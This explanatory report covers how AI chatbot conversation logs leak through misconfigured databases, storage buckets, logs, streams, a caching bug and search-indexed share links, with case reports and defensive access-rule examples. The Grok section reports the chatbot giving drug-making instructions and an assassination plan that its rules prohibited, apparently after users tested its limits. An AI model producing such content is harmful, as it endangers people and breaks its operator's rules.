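# Leaked AI chat logs: how conversations are exposed, what they reveal and who is responsible

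## How AI conversations are stored and how they become public

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most chatbot services keep a record of what users type, which together with the answers and any attached account data is called a conversation log. People ask chatbots about homework and recipes, but also about illness, debt, divorce and the police, so the logs contain much that users would not show a stranger. Strangers have sometimes been able to read them. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), a security researcher reported accessing 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Codeway's app Chat & Ask AI through an open database.

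A single message to an AI chatbot may pass through the computers of four or five companies before an answer comes back, though on the screen the chat looks like an exchange between two parties. Several of those companies may keep a copy for their own reasons.

### The path of one message

Suppose someone types this into a chat app on a phone: "I've had panic attacks since the divorce and I can't let my manager find out. Should I ask my doctor about medication?"

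Many apps save recent chats on the user's phone, so the first copy of a conversation may be there. *Local* chatbots run entirely on the user's own machine, but *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found that the consumer software around them can also keep prompts on disk in plain text, where anyone with access to the files can read them.

Many chat apps are wrapper apps, which pass the user's messages to another company's model instead of running their own. They show the user the reply and usually keep their own copy of the conversation. Developers keep these copies so that users can reread old chats and continue them on another device. They also use them to find out why something broke. Developers can read everything they store unless they have taken unusual precautions.

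Most small developers rent a hosted backend instead of running their own servers. A hosted backend is a ready-made package of database, login system and file storage, sold by services such as Google's Firebase and its competitor Supabase. The text of the panic-attack message goes into the database. If the user attaches a photograph of a prescription, the photograph goes into a storage bucket, a named container for files on the rented machines.

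In an older design, the developer's own server checks every request before it reaches the database. With a hosted backend, the app on the phone can query the database directly. The app has to contain the database's web address, so anybody can extract the address and send requests too. The backend restricts these requests with access rules, which are conditions it checks before releasing or changing a record. Firebase's *Basic Security Rules* calls them "the only safeguard blocking access for malicious users".

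A sound rule for a chat app allows access to a conversation only if the requester's ID matches the owner's (in Firebase's notation, `request.auth.uid == userId`). At the start, Firebase lets developers choose between a locked mode and a test mode that allows anyone in, which is often more convenient while they are building the app. If the released app still uses the test setting, anyone who guesses the project's ID can steal, alter or delete the data, as Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* warns. The same guide describes a subtler mistake, a rule that checks whether a person has logged in but not who they are. In an app with open registration, that rule exposes every user's conversations to anyone who makes an account.

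Supabase controls access to data through row-level security. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a rule to an extra condition added to every query, so that a request for all conversations returns only the asker's own. If the developer never switches it on for a table in the standard "public" area, anyone with the project's web address can read and change the rows, according to Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*. For years the default settings made accidental exposure easy, because every new table in that area was immediately reachable through Supabase's public interface. Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would no longer be reachable by default, from 30 May 2026 for new projects and from 30 October for existing ones. It explained that a human once reviewed each change to a database, but coding agents and scripts now create many tables without review. Tables created before the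 change keep their old permissions.

To get an answer, the app can send the message straight to an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers, or to a router, which forwards each request to one of several providers. Encryption protects the message in transit, but the usual kind of router decrypts it before forwarding it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such routers in *What the Middleman Delivers* but could not measure storage, because a router can keep every conversation and still return correct answers.

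OpenRouter, which passes apps' requests to AI models, says that for traffic under its zero-data-retention policy it keeps no prompts or responses after processing, unless the customer asks it to store them or it has to hold suspected child sexual abuse material for review and reporting. LiteLLM offers a hosted gateway that does a similar job. Under its *Data Retention Policy*, the company keeps prompts, generated text and logs for as long as the customer's account is active. The customer is normally the app's developer, so the person using the app has no account with the router to close and has probably never heard of it.

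Each provider behind a router also has its own logging and training policy. A developer can tell OpenRouter to use only providers that promise zero data retention, meaning that they don't keep prompts and answers after processing a request. Even then, OpenRouter may by default send requests from ordinary self-service accounts to providers that can retain prompts to prevent abuse. It doesn't do this for enterprise accounts.

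The last stop is the provider, which runs the model. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two kinds of stored copy. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or a safety need requires it. "Application state" is the data a feature must store to work, and for some features it stays until the developer deletes it. OpenAI doesn't train its models on this traffic unless the developer opts in.

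Approved customers can get zero data retention directly from OpenAI, though the company still keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child abuse material. Safety is also the main argument against zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that some serious misuse is visible only across many interactions, so it is hard to detect if nobody keeps them. OpenAI's answer is an automated system that examines content under the customer's control and sends OpenAI only a limited warning. Anthropic instead required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

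Models generally carry nothing over from one request to the next, so many apps resend the earlier part of the conversation with each new message. A company that logs a single late request may therefore hold the whole conversation up to that point. If the company at the end of the chain promises not to keep chats, that promise doesn't cover copies stored closer to the user. For example, a wrapper could truthfully advertise that its model supplier keeps nothing while its own database holds every chat since the user signed up.

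Someone who uses ChatGPT directly deals with fewer companies, but their chats are not necessarily stored for less time. OpenAI saves chats until the user deletes them and then erases them within 30 days, with some exceptions. Even a "temporary" chat may be kept for up to 30 days for safety purposes. By default, OpenAI may also use individual users' content to improve its models, whereas it does not use developers' content by default. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept them indefinitely.

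### Share links, search engines and trackers

Users also publish conversations themselves. A share link is a web address that shows a copy of a conversation to anyone who has it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users with personal accounts can't limit a link to named people or set an expiry date. Deleting the link stops future visits, but a recipient who has already continued the conversation keeps their copy.

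A share link keeps a conversation private only while the address stays with the people it was meant for. There is no central register of web pages, so Google's crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, finds many new addresses by following links on pages it has already downloaded. Google then analyses each new page and may store it in its index, the database it uses to answer searches. If someone posts a share link on a public forum, the conversation can therefore appear in a stranger's search results.

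Site owners can keep a page out of search results with an instruction called noindex, placed in the page or sent along with it. A search engine's crawler has to fetch the page to see the instruction. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* notes that if a site also blocks the crawler from the page, the crawler can't see the noindex, and the page may still appear in results. If a site adds the instruction after the page has been crawled, months may pass before the crawler returns. OpenAI says that it does not intend its share pages to be indexed, but that this doesn't make a link private.

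Trackers can expose what a conversation is about even if the user never shares a link to it. A tracker is third-party code on a web page that reports a visitor's activity to an advertising or analytics company, often including the page's address and title. Chat sites commonly use an automatic summary of the conversation as the page title. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) found such titles going to trackers on 21 of the 42 platforms it examined.

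### Exposure, theft and lawful disclosure

News reports tend to call all of these events leaks or breaches, which obscures the difference between exposure and theft. A log is exposed if people who should not be able to read it can, whether or not anyone does. Proving theft takes separate evidence, such as access records showing a bulk download by an unknown party, or the data turning up for sale. A researcher who opens an unprotected database proves that it was exposed, but usually cannot tell whether someone with worse intentions got in earlier. The developer may not know either if it kept no record of who connected.

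Exposures also differ in cause. In a misconfiguration, the software works as configured, but the settings give more access than the operator intended. A software bug is a fault in the code, which can show a user somebody else's chat history even when every setting is correct. In a break-in, an intruder gets past a working control, perhaps with a stolen password.

These categories are hard to apply when default settings are involved. If a developer kept Supabase's old default and never enabled row-level security, it seems fair to blame either the developer's misconfiguration or the platform's bad design. A share link that appears in a search engine is even harder to classify, because every component may have worked as designed. Whether it counts as an exposure depends on what the user had reason to expect when they pressed the share button.

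Companies also disclose chats lawfully, without any safeguard failing. OpenAI (2025) says its American company gives chat content to law enforcement only on a valid warrant or equivalent, except in emergencies. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. In the first half of 2026 it received 146 requests. Although requests nearly doubled, they affect far fewer people than a single open database, which can expose millions. Parties to civil lawsuits can demand user data too, and OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users first where it legally can. A court can also order a company to preserve chats it would otherwise erase, and such an order applied to OpenAI until September 2025.

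Employers can have some control over work chats without a court order. On a company's ChatGPT workspace, the employer's retention policy can determine when chats are deleted. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI's enterprise terms leave users without sole control over who sees or deletes their conversations. This is a third party's reading, and it doesn't establish how often employers look at chats. Still, a work account is a poor place to ask about something an employee wants to keep from a manager, such as panic attacks.

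### Why a chat log reveals more than a search history

Someone with the same worry might type only "panic attack medication" into a search engine. A nurse or a student writing an essay could have typed the same words. The chat message adds the divorce, the job, the wish for secrecy and the plan to see a doctor, in the writer's own sentences. The chatbot's reply will probably repeat much of it.

King and colleagues argue that chats may disclose far more context than a search query, that the back-and-forth of dialogue may draw out more, and that users also upload documents, images and voice recordings. Their argument is based on the form of the medium, and many chats reveal no more than a search for the weather. I think the accumulation of chats would matter more to someone reading a stolen archive.

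Someone who reads months of a user's messages can combine a first name from one, a town from another and an employer from a third, even though no single message identifies the user.

Most platforms automatically title each conversation with a short summary for the user's convenience, as Bekos and colleagues describe. A list of past chats might include "Panic attacks after divorce", "Hiding illness from employer" and "Custody and mental health records". Anyone who obtains the list can learn most of what matters without opening a conversation.

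### What each kind of evidence can answer

Case reports, usually by security researchers or journalists, can establish that a particular log was open and how that happened. They give little idea of how common the fault is, because databases found to be locked are rarely reported. To measure that, researchers scan many apps for the same fault and calculate the share of those apps that have it.

Controlled tests can check for exposure in places that a scan can't reach. A tester can record what a browser sends to trackers, or put a canary, a unique fake secret, into a prompt and watch for anyone using it. Use of the canary shows that someone read the prompt, but non-use is much weaker evidence that nobody did, because someone could read the secret without using it.

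Analyzing exposed conversations shows what some people rely on chatbots for, but people whose chats became public may not resemble other users. Surveys and interviews cover what users thought would happen to their words. Evidence of harm has to link a particular exposure to a particular injury, such as blackmail or a lost job; an open database alone isn't enough to show harm. Courts and regulators decide who is liable under existing law, though how developers and platforms should divide the responsibility is still debatable.

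## Case reports: databases and storage left open

Codeway, founded in Istanbul in 2020, makes the phone app Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper that lets users pick a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On 20 January 2026 a security researcher who goes by Harry warned Codeway that outsiders could read users' conversations, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

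### What the Codeway database held

The figures of 300 million messages and more than 25 million users come from Harry. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* relied on Harry's account and on emails the outlet had seen. Harry extracted and analyzed a sample of one million messages from 60,000 users, so the findings about content rest on roughly one in every 300 of the messages accessible in the database.

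For each user, the database held a file with the complete chat history and the times of the chats. The file also recorded which model the person had chosen, how they had configured it and what they had named the chatbot. Some users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly, or asked it to write suicide notes. Others had asked how to make methamphetamine or hack various apps. A news story would pick alarming examples like these, and they don't show how many of the million messages were similar.

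The 300 million messages average 12 for each of the 25 million users. If the count includes the chatbot's replies, the average user wrote about six. That looks more like trying an app out than confiding in it, though a minority may have written hundreds. Harry's sample averages almost 17 messages per user, so it may overrepresent heavier users.

Codeway fixed the fault within hours of the warning, according to Malwarebytes. The fix covered all its apps, because the exposed data included records from users of its other products. Such a quick repair suggests that the company only had to change some settings. Hackread noted that the database may have been open for a long time before January. Harry then scanned other companies' apps for the same fault.

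### Why signing in did not protect the chats

404 Media traced the exposure to how Codeway had set up Firebase, its hosted backend. Firebase makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and Codeway's setup let those users reach the stored data.

A developer building a chatbot app may create its database in Firebase's locked mode, which blocks every request, including the app's own. The app can't use the database until the developer writes an access rule, and the quickest rule that looks at all secure lets in anyone who has signed in. Firebase suggests this rule as a convenience during development but advises developers not to leave data open to every signed-in user. With the rule in place, the app shows each user their own chats as intended, and nothing on the screen indicates that the database would also release other users' chats.

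Here is the weak rule, followed by one that limits each user to their own records. Both follow Google's documentation and are written for an app that stores every chat under its owner's ID.

```
// Weak: any signed-in user can reach every chat
match /chats/{userId}/{chatId} {
  allow read, write: if request.auth != null;
}

// Owner only: users can reach their own chats
match /chats/{userId}/{chatId} {
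  allow read, write: if request.auth != null
                     && request.auth.uid == userId;
}
```

`request.auth` contains Firebase's information about the person making the request, and it is `null` if they haven't signed in. The weak rule's condition is therefore true for anybody with an account. Suppose Ana's chats are stored under her ID, and Ben opens his own account. Once he signs in, the weak rule allows him to read Ana's chats. The owner-only rule also requires his ID to match the one in the record's address, so it blocks his request. Because the weak rule also covers `write`, Ben could change or delete Ana's chats.

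A login check offers less protection when accounts are easy to get, and a chat app wants as many sign-ups as possible. Google's *Security Rules and Firebase Authentication* lists "anonymous" as one way of signing in, alongside passwords, phone numbers and Google accounts. A developer using Firebase can switch this on so that people can start chatting before they register. Anonymous visitors then count as authenticated, so the weak rule lets them read everything.

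Companies that try to restrict an internal chatbot to their own staff can also leave it open to outsiders. Google Cloud warns about rules that check whether a user's email address ends in the company's domain but not whether the user has verified the address. An outsider could sign up with an invented address at that domain and get the same access as an employee.

Published accounts of the Codeway fault differ slightly. Hackread described rules set to public, which would let in people who hadn't signed in. Malwarebytes also explained the incident in terms of public rules, which it called one of the most common Firebase mistakes. 404 Media reported that a person first had to become a signed-in user. Its version is probably closer to what happened, because it comes from Harry's own account. The practical result for Codeway's users was the same, because anyone could get a login.

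A developer checking an app, though, has to test for the two rules differently. A request from someone who hasn't signed in would reveal a public rule but not the weak login rule. To catch that one, the developer has to sign in as one user and try to read another user's record. Google's Rules Playground can simulate requests from a particular user or an anonymous one.

Google's defaults explain only part of this, because a developer has to choose test mode or loosen the locked rules. Firebase's guide is inconsistent about file storage. Its text describes a locked mode in which signed-in users can reach the storage buckets, but the sample rule beneath denies everyone. The guide also describes a rule that lets anyone read a record but only its owner edit it, and suggests it for "a chat app or blog". That makes sense for a public chat room, but a developer who followed the official guide and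 used this rule for an AI chatbot would make every conversation public. There is no evidence that Codeway did this.

Google Cloud also describes a stricter setup in which the rules block all requests from apps and only the developer's server-side code can read the database. This setup removes the risk of a badly written rule, but many developers choose a hosted backend to avoid writing server-side code.

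### 302.ai and the companies behind a chatbot

302.ai sells access to many companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026 Cybernews, a news site with its own security research team, reported that the company had left a Microsoft Azure storage bucket open to the public. The bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's article on the investigation, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

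Reports differ on the number of files. Tech Times UK and Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, put it at about 17.6 million, while Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, put it at over 18 million. The lower figure looks more reliable because Tech Times UK attributes both it and a breakdown by file type to Cybernews.

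The breakdown also shows why the number of files is a poor measure of the damage. Images, videos and audio made up about 98 percent of the data by volume. Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs, which is less than one percent of the files. Each log contained the prompts, the responses, the time, the model's name and the cost of the exchange. About 26,000 ZIP archives held summaries of conversations and the files people had attached to them, and a single archive could harm someone more than thousands of generated images.

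Some logs contained dates of birth and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Others came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer, which Cybernews did not name. Its customers thought they were contacting a shop and had little reason to know that 302.ai existed or was storing their questions, so they could not have checked its security first. The report did not establish that the bucket held all of the manufacturer's support chats.

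302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers were not certain how the bucket had become public, but thought it was probably an accident. They found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files. The storage belonged to 302.ai, so the case does not suggest a breach at OpenAI or any other company whose models 302.ai resold.

An older case involved WotNot, which builds customized chatbots for businesses. In August 2024, Cybernews found one of the company's Google Cloud buckets open, with 346,381 files inside, according to Electronics Media's *WotNot exposes 346K sensitive customer files*. The files included identity documents, resumes and medical records. In a statement included in Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*, WotNot said it had changed the bucket's policies "to accommodate a specific use case" and had failed to check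 who could then reach it.

WotNot added that it provides private instances for enterprise customers. The affected businesses seem to have been on its free plan, so their choice of plan left the people whose documents leaked with less protection.

### Logs and live streams

Codeway's database stored chats so that users could reread them. Companies also copy conversations into systems that users never see, and those systems can be open even if the main database is secured.

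DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, drew wide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. That month the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's defenses from the outside and within minutes found a database that required no password. The database ran on ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store and analyze logs. It contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own services. Anyone who connected had full control of the database and could have altered the records as well as read them.

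By the time Fortune (2025) reported Wiz's findings on 31 January, DeepSeek had closed the database, "promptly" according to Wiz. Many entries in such a log record routine software operations, so the million log entries do not represent a million conversations. Wiz listed what the database contained but ran no more intrusive queries. This protected users, but it also means that nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many people's chats were there.

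DeepSeek is a model developer, so the case also shows that model developers can make this mistake, as small wrapper apps do. A user who chose DeepSeek's own service over a third-party app would still have been exposed.

The companion apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat exposed messages as people sent them. Both came from Imagime Interactive, a Hong Kong company, and let users chat with artificial romantic partners. Imagime used Kafka, a system that passes a continuous stream of records between parts of a service. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) compares Kafka's central component, the broker, to a post office. Imagime's broker had no protection, so an outsider who connected to it could also receive the messages.

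Cybernews discovered the broker on 28 August 2025, according to teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. The broker was streaming conversations in real time, with links to users' personal photos and images the apps had generated. More than 400,000 people had used the two apps. Fox News reported that the leak exposed over 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos. The records also showed how much individual users had spent.

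These figures amount to more than 100 messages per user, about nine times the average at Chat & Ask AI. The researchers may have counted messages differently, but a gap that large probably reflects how people use companion apps. A person can ask a general assistant one question and leave, whereas a simulated relationship requires ongoing conversation. The companion apps exposed far fewer people than Codeway did, but probably revealed much more about each of them.

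heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* dates the exposure from the end of August to the middle of September. The start of that period matches the day Cybernews found the broker, so it may simply be the first day on which anyone outside the company is known to have looked. The end date is more informative. The stream kept running for more than two weeks after the discovery, and people went on writing to their companions in the meantime. Both apps have since disappeared from the app stores.

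The amount of data researchers find in an exposed log or stream can understate how much was exposed over time. In 2025, Vyro AI, which makes image and chatbot apps, left open a server that stored only a few days' worth of logs. But search engines had indexed it as early as February, and it may have stayed open for months, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*. An intruder who came back every few days could have collected far more than the researchers saw. The logs also included authentication tokens, temporary codes that keep a user logged in. An attacker could have used a stolen token to take over the account and read its older chats, even if those were in a separate, properly locked database.

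### Bondu and the Google login

Bondu sells a soft toy that talks with children. In January 2026, two researchers signed in to the company's web console with an ordinary Google account and were able to read children's conversations. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reported that anyone with a Gmail address could have done the same. The console had the same weakness as the Firebase rule that admits every signed-in user. Google's login confirmed only that a visitor controlled a Google account, but the console gave every such visitor access to everything.

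The console displayed each child's name and date of birth, the names of relatives, the developmental "goals" that parents had set for the toy, and full transcripts of conversations. Bondu confirmed to the researchers that more than 50,000 transcripts were accessible, which dev.ua described as essentially every conversation the toys had ever had, apart from those deleted by hand. The figure counts conversations, and one child could have had many, so headlines such as the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) are easy to misread as referring to 50,000 children.

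This exposure was small beside Codeway's 300 million messages, but the records were unusually complete. A favorite snack mentioned to a toy reveals little by itself, but combined with the child's full name, birthday and family members, it gives a stranger enough to pass for someone the child knows. The parents had entered some of this information themselves to make the toy more useful.

Bondu shut the console soon after the researchers contacted the company, and it found no evidence of misuse by anyone else, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. Bondu may have records of who logged in, so its statement is better evidence than an outsider's would be, but the company also has a strong interest in finding no misuse.

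A much larger toy exposure followed in October 2026. The Verge found that researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from about 68,000 Eiliko robots, apparently every one in active use (TechSpot, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots*, 2026). That is around 190 conversations per robot.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

An early and widely known exposure of chat data was caused by a software bug rather than a wrong setting. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in redis-py, open-source software that ChatGPT used to fetch user information from a cache, a temporary store that saves the service from querying its main database each time.

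ChatGPT's servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, its answer could stay behind in the connection, and the next request on that connection might receive it. Usually this caused an error. Occasionally the leftover answer matched the type the next request expected, so ChatGPT showed one person's data to another. The bug became noticeable after OpenAI made a change at 1 a.m. that sharply increased the number of canceled requests.

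The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to others. The bug may have revealed payment details, such as a billing address and the last four digits of a card, for 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added a check that, like the owner-only rule in Firebase, limits users to their own cached data.

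OpenAI could contact the subscribers whose payment details were at risk because it could identify them by combining several sources of data. A company that finds its database open to the whole internet may be unable to identify the people affected. If it kept no record of connections, its only options are to warn all its users or none of them.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets the five main misconfigurations beside the ChatGPT bug. "Not established" means that there is no reliable public account either way.

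| Service | Component left open | Setting at fault | Size | Time open | Time to repair | Users told | Access by outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI | Firebase backend | Access rules too broad | 300 million messages, over 25 million users | Unknown, possibly long | Hours after warning | Not established | Researcher only |
| 302.ai | Azure storage bucket | Public access, reason unknown | 17.6 million files, over 144,000 chat logs | Unknown | Unknown | Not established | Researchers only |
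| DeepSeek | ClickHouse database | No password required | Over 1 million log entries | Unknown; entries date from 6 January 2025 | "Promptly" | Not established | Researchers only |
| Chattee and GiMe | Kafka broker | No access control | Over 43 million messages, over 400,000 users | At least 28 August to mid-September 2025 | Over two weeks after discovery | Not established | Researchers only |
| Bondu | Web console | Any Google account accepted | Over 50,000 transcripts | Unknown | Soon after warning | Not established | Researchers only |
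| ChatGPT, 2023 | Shared connections to a cache | None (software bug) | Chat titles, number unknown; payment details of 1.2% of active subscribers | About nine hours, possibly longer | Service offline the same day | Yes, for payment details | Yes, other users saw chat titles |

The sizes are in different units, so ranking the cases by them would be misleading. The repair times are easier to interpret. Codeway fixed its problem within hours, so it is hard to argue that better protection would have been too expensive. The delay at Imagime looks more like a failure to respond than a difficult repair, though the company has not explained it.

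These cases are not a representative sample of chatbot services. Cybernews found several of the exposures described above, including those at 302.ai, WotNot and the companion apps, so they partly reflect where one research team looked. Wiz chose DeepSeek because the company was suddenly famous. Outside researchers are also good at finding storage left open to the public, but much less likely to notice an employee reading chats or an access rule that fails only for certain records. Editors then select from what the researchers find, and sensational cases, such as a sex doll company's support chats, get more coverage than mundane ones. This selection doesn't make the individual reports less accurate, but it means nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

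It is even harder to tell whether anyone else copied the data. Cybernews found no evidence of malicious access at 302.ai, but outsiders normally learn of a theft only if the files turn up somewhere. 302.ai could get a better answer from its own access records, if they go back far enough.

Researchers can also create more copies of exposed chats. Harry copied a million messages from Codeway's database to find out what was in it, without the consent of the people who wrote them. Wiz read much less at DeepSeek, so it learned less about who was affected.

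## Case reports: shared chats that appeared in search engines

On 30 July 2025 the business magazine Fast Company reported that shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google searches. Someone had created each of these public pages by pressing a share button, whereas the databases described above held chats that users had never tried to show anyone. There was no break-in, and OpenAI's servers were working as configured. Similar reports followed about Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and about Anthropic's Claude. The problem was already known, because Google had removed transcripts of its own chatbot, Bard, from search results in 2023.

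### How a share link reaches a search engine

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about her panic attacks and presses "share" so her sister can read the answer. The company copies the conversation so far to a new web page. The page opens without a login because the sister may not have an account, so its only protection is an address too long and random to guess. The sister then posts the link on a public forum to ask whether the advice is sound. Google's crawler follows the link and downloads the page. Unless the crawler finds an instruction not to list the page, strangers may then find the chat by searching for words Ana typed.

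The random address gives little protection after that. A company normally keeps all its shared chats under one path, such as claude.ai/share, and Google's "site:" operator limits a search to addresses under a given path. One short query can therefore bring up hundreds of strangers' conversations.

Site owners have two controls. One is the noindex instruction, which can go in the page's code, as a tag, or in the header, the information that the server sends along with the page. The other is robots.txt, a text file for the whole site that lists the paths crawlers should not download. For shared chats, the two might look like this:

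```
# In robots.txt: crawlers should not download shared chats
User-agent: *
Disallow: /share/

# In the header of each shared page: search engines should not list it
X-Robots-Tag: noindex
```

A noindex rule keeps a page out of Google's results only if Google's crawler can read the page. If robots.txt blocks the crawler, it never sees the rule, and Google can still list the page's address after finding a link to it on another site. Using both is therefore worse for keeping a page out of Google than using noindex alone. According to Google's documentation, writing the noindex rule in robots.txt itself doesn't work either.

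A page is somewhat less exposed if Google lists its address without retrieving its text. A search for something Ana typed shouldn't find the page, but a "site:" search can still bring up the address, and anyone who clicks on it sees the whole conversation.

### ChatGPT's checkbox

ChatGPT keeps chats private unless the user shares them. In July 2025, a shared chat could appear in Google only if the user also ticked a checkbox labeled "Make this chat discoverable". The checkbox was empty by default and appeared in a dialog headed "Public link created", with a line underneath that read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". Willison (2025) recorded the wording in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*.

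OpenAI had added the option with little publicity. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) could not establish when the option first appeared. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Blocks ChatGPT Conversations From Indexing by Search Engines* reports that the line about web searches was in a small grey font.

The first count of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's index, made with a "site:" search, was nearly 4,500. Dataconomy's *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google search* (2025) cautioned that this might not be the total. Within a week, *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reported that a researcher had downloaded nearly 100,000 indexed chats, a figure OpenAI did not dispute. The investigative site Digital Digging reported that OpenAI had cleared nearly 50,000 chats from Google's index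 in one day.

The researcher's figure is probably the best of the three, because it counts conversations that somebody collected. It is still tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience, which Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, put at almost 700 million people a week. That is about 7,000 weekly users for each indexed chat.

OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear", Morris reported, but by 1 August it had decided to withdraw the feature. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, described the checkbox as a short-lived experiment to help people find useful conversations. He said OpenAI was removing it because it created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* includes the full statement, in which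 OpenAI also promised to get the listed chats removed from search engines.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, was not satisfied with calling the feature an experiment. She objected that technology companies "use the general population as guinea pigs" and wait to see whether anyone complains, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*.

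### Grok's share button

Musk used OpenAI's embarrassment to promote Grok, posting "Grok FTW" ("for the win"), but Grok's design gave users less protection than ChatGPT's. A Grok chat stayed private until the user pressed the share button. xAI then published it on Grok's website, on a page with its own address that was open to search engines. Grok had no separate checkbox for users to choose whether a shared chat could appear in search results. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, found no disclaimer that shared chats could become public.

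In August 2025 Forbes counted more than 370,000 Grok chats on Google. The BBC's own search found nearly 300,000, according to its article *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*. Some chats may have disappeared between the two searches, or Google's estimate may have changed. Google listed about three times as many Grok chats as ChatGPT chats by the BBC's count, and more than three and a half times as many by Forbes' count, although far more people used ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because the two features may have been available for different lengths of time. Still, a gap that size suggests that most people who share a chat won't tick a box to make it searchable, and that xAI's decision not to offer one put many more conversations into Google.

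The indexed chats included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Some contained answers that xAI's rules prohibited. In one, Grok gave detailed instructions for making a Class A drug, the most strictly controlled category in Britain. In another, it produced a plan for assassinating Musk. Forbes also found instructions for making bombs.

These answers don't show that the users were planning crimes. The BBC saw signs that some were testing what Grok would agree to, and people who trick a chatbot into an outrageous answer have an obvious reason to share it. But once Google had listed the drug instructions, readers could get them without persuading Grok to write them.

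Some Grok users may have wanted their chats to be public. Nolan reported that marketers were discussing whether they could script chats that mentioned their products and share them to improve their search rankings. The 370,000 figure therefore counts all public pages, including an unknown number that were public on purpose. xAI did not respond when Forbes asked for comment.

### Meta AI's Discover feed

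Meta's AI app had a public feed of users' conversations, called Discover, where strangers could see chats without using a search engine. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that in June 2025 people were sharing text conversations, audio clips and images there, "seemingly by accident". The feed appeared on the home screen when someone first opened the iPhone app.

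A user who chose to share a chat saw two options. "Post to feed" came with the explanation that anyone could see the conversation and engage with it. "Share a link" was for sending the conversation to specific people. To publish a chat, the user had to open the share box and then choose the feed.

Willison thought Meta's wording was clear enough for anyone to understand, but still considered the feature much worse than ChatGPT's checkbox, because an app with millions of users will always have some who press buttons without understanding the consequences. Meta's case is not firm proof that clear labels fail, because Willison copied the wording in August and warned that Meta might have rewritten it recently. The people who posted by mistake in June may have seen something vaguer.

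Google indexed Discover posts too, and Meta was still allowing this in August, according to Nolan. CPO Magazine reported that Meta had changed the feed to show only posts that its staff had created or approved. That would stop new accidental posts from appearing in the app, but it wouldn't by itself remove older posts from Google.

### Claude in 2025 and again in 2026

Google listed just under 600 shared Claude chats in September 2025, by its own estimate, according to *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (Martin, 2025). An Anthropic spokesperson said that users had posted the links online and that the company blocked search engines from crawling its site. Anthropic used robots.txt, which stops a crawler from downloading a page but doesn't stop Google from listing the address.

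The listings disappeared on the day Forbes published its report. Ten months later, over the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, Reddit users found that a simple Google search again produced a long list of Claude chats. More than 200 conversations were visible in Google, according to a BBC report republished by Hiru News. Bing showed about 612 results when WIRED checked. Nobody has published a count of the people affected.

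Claude chats are private by default. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online*, compared the notices users saw when they shared a chat and when they published an artifact, which is a document or small app made with the chatbot. The notice for chats said that sharing would create a "public" link which "anyone with the link can view", but it didn't mention search engines. The notice for artifacts was much more direct, warning that publishing would make the artifact "potentially visible in search engine results".

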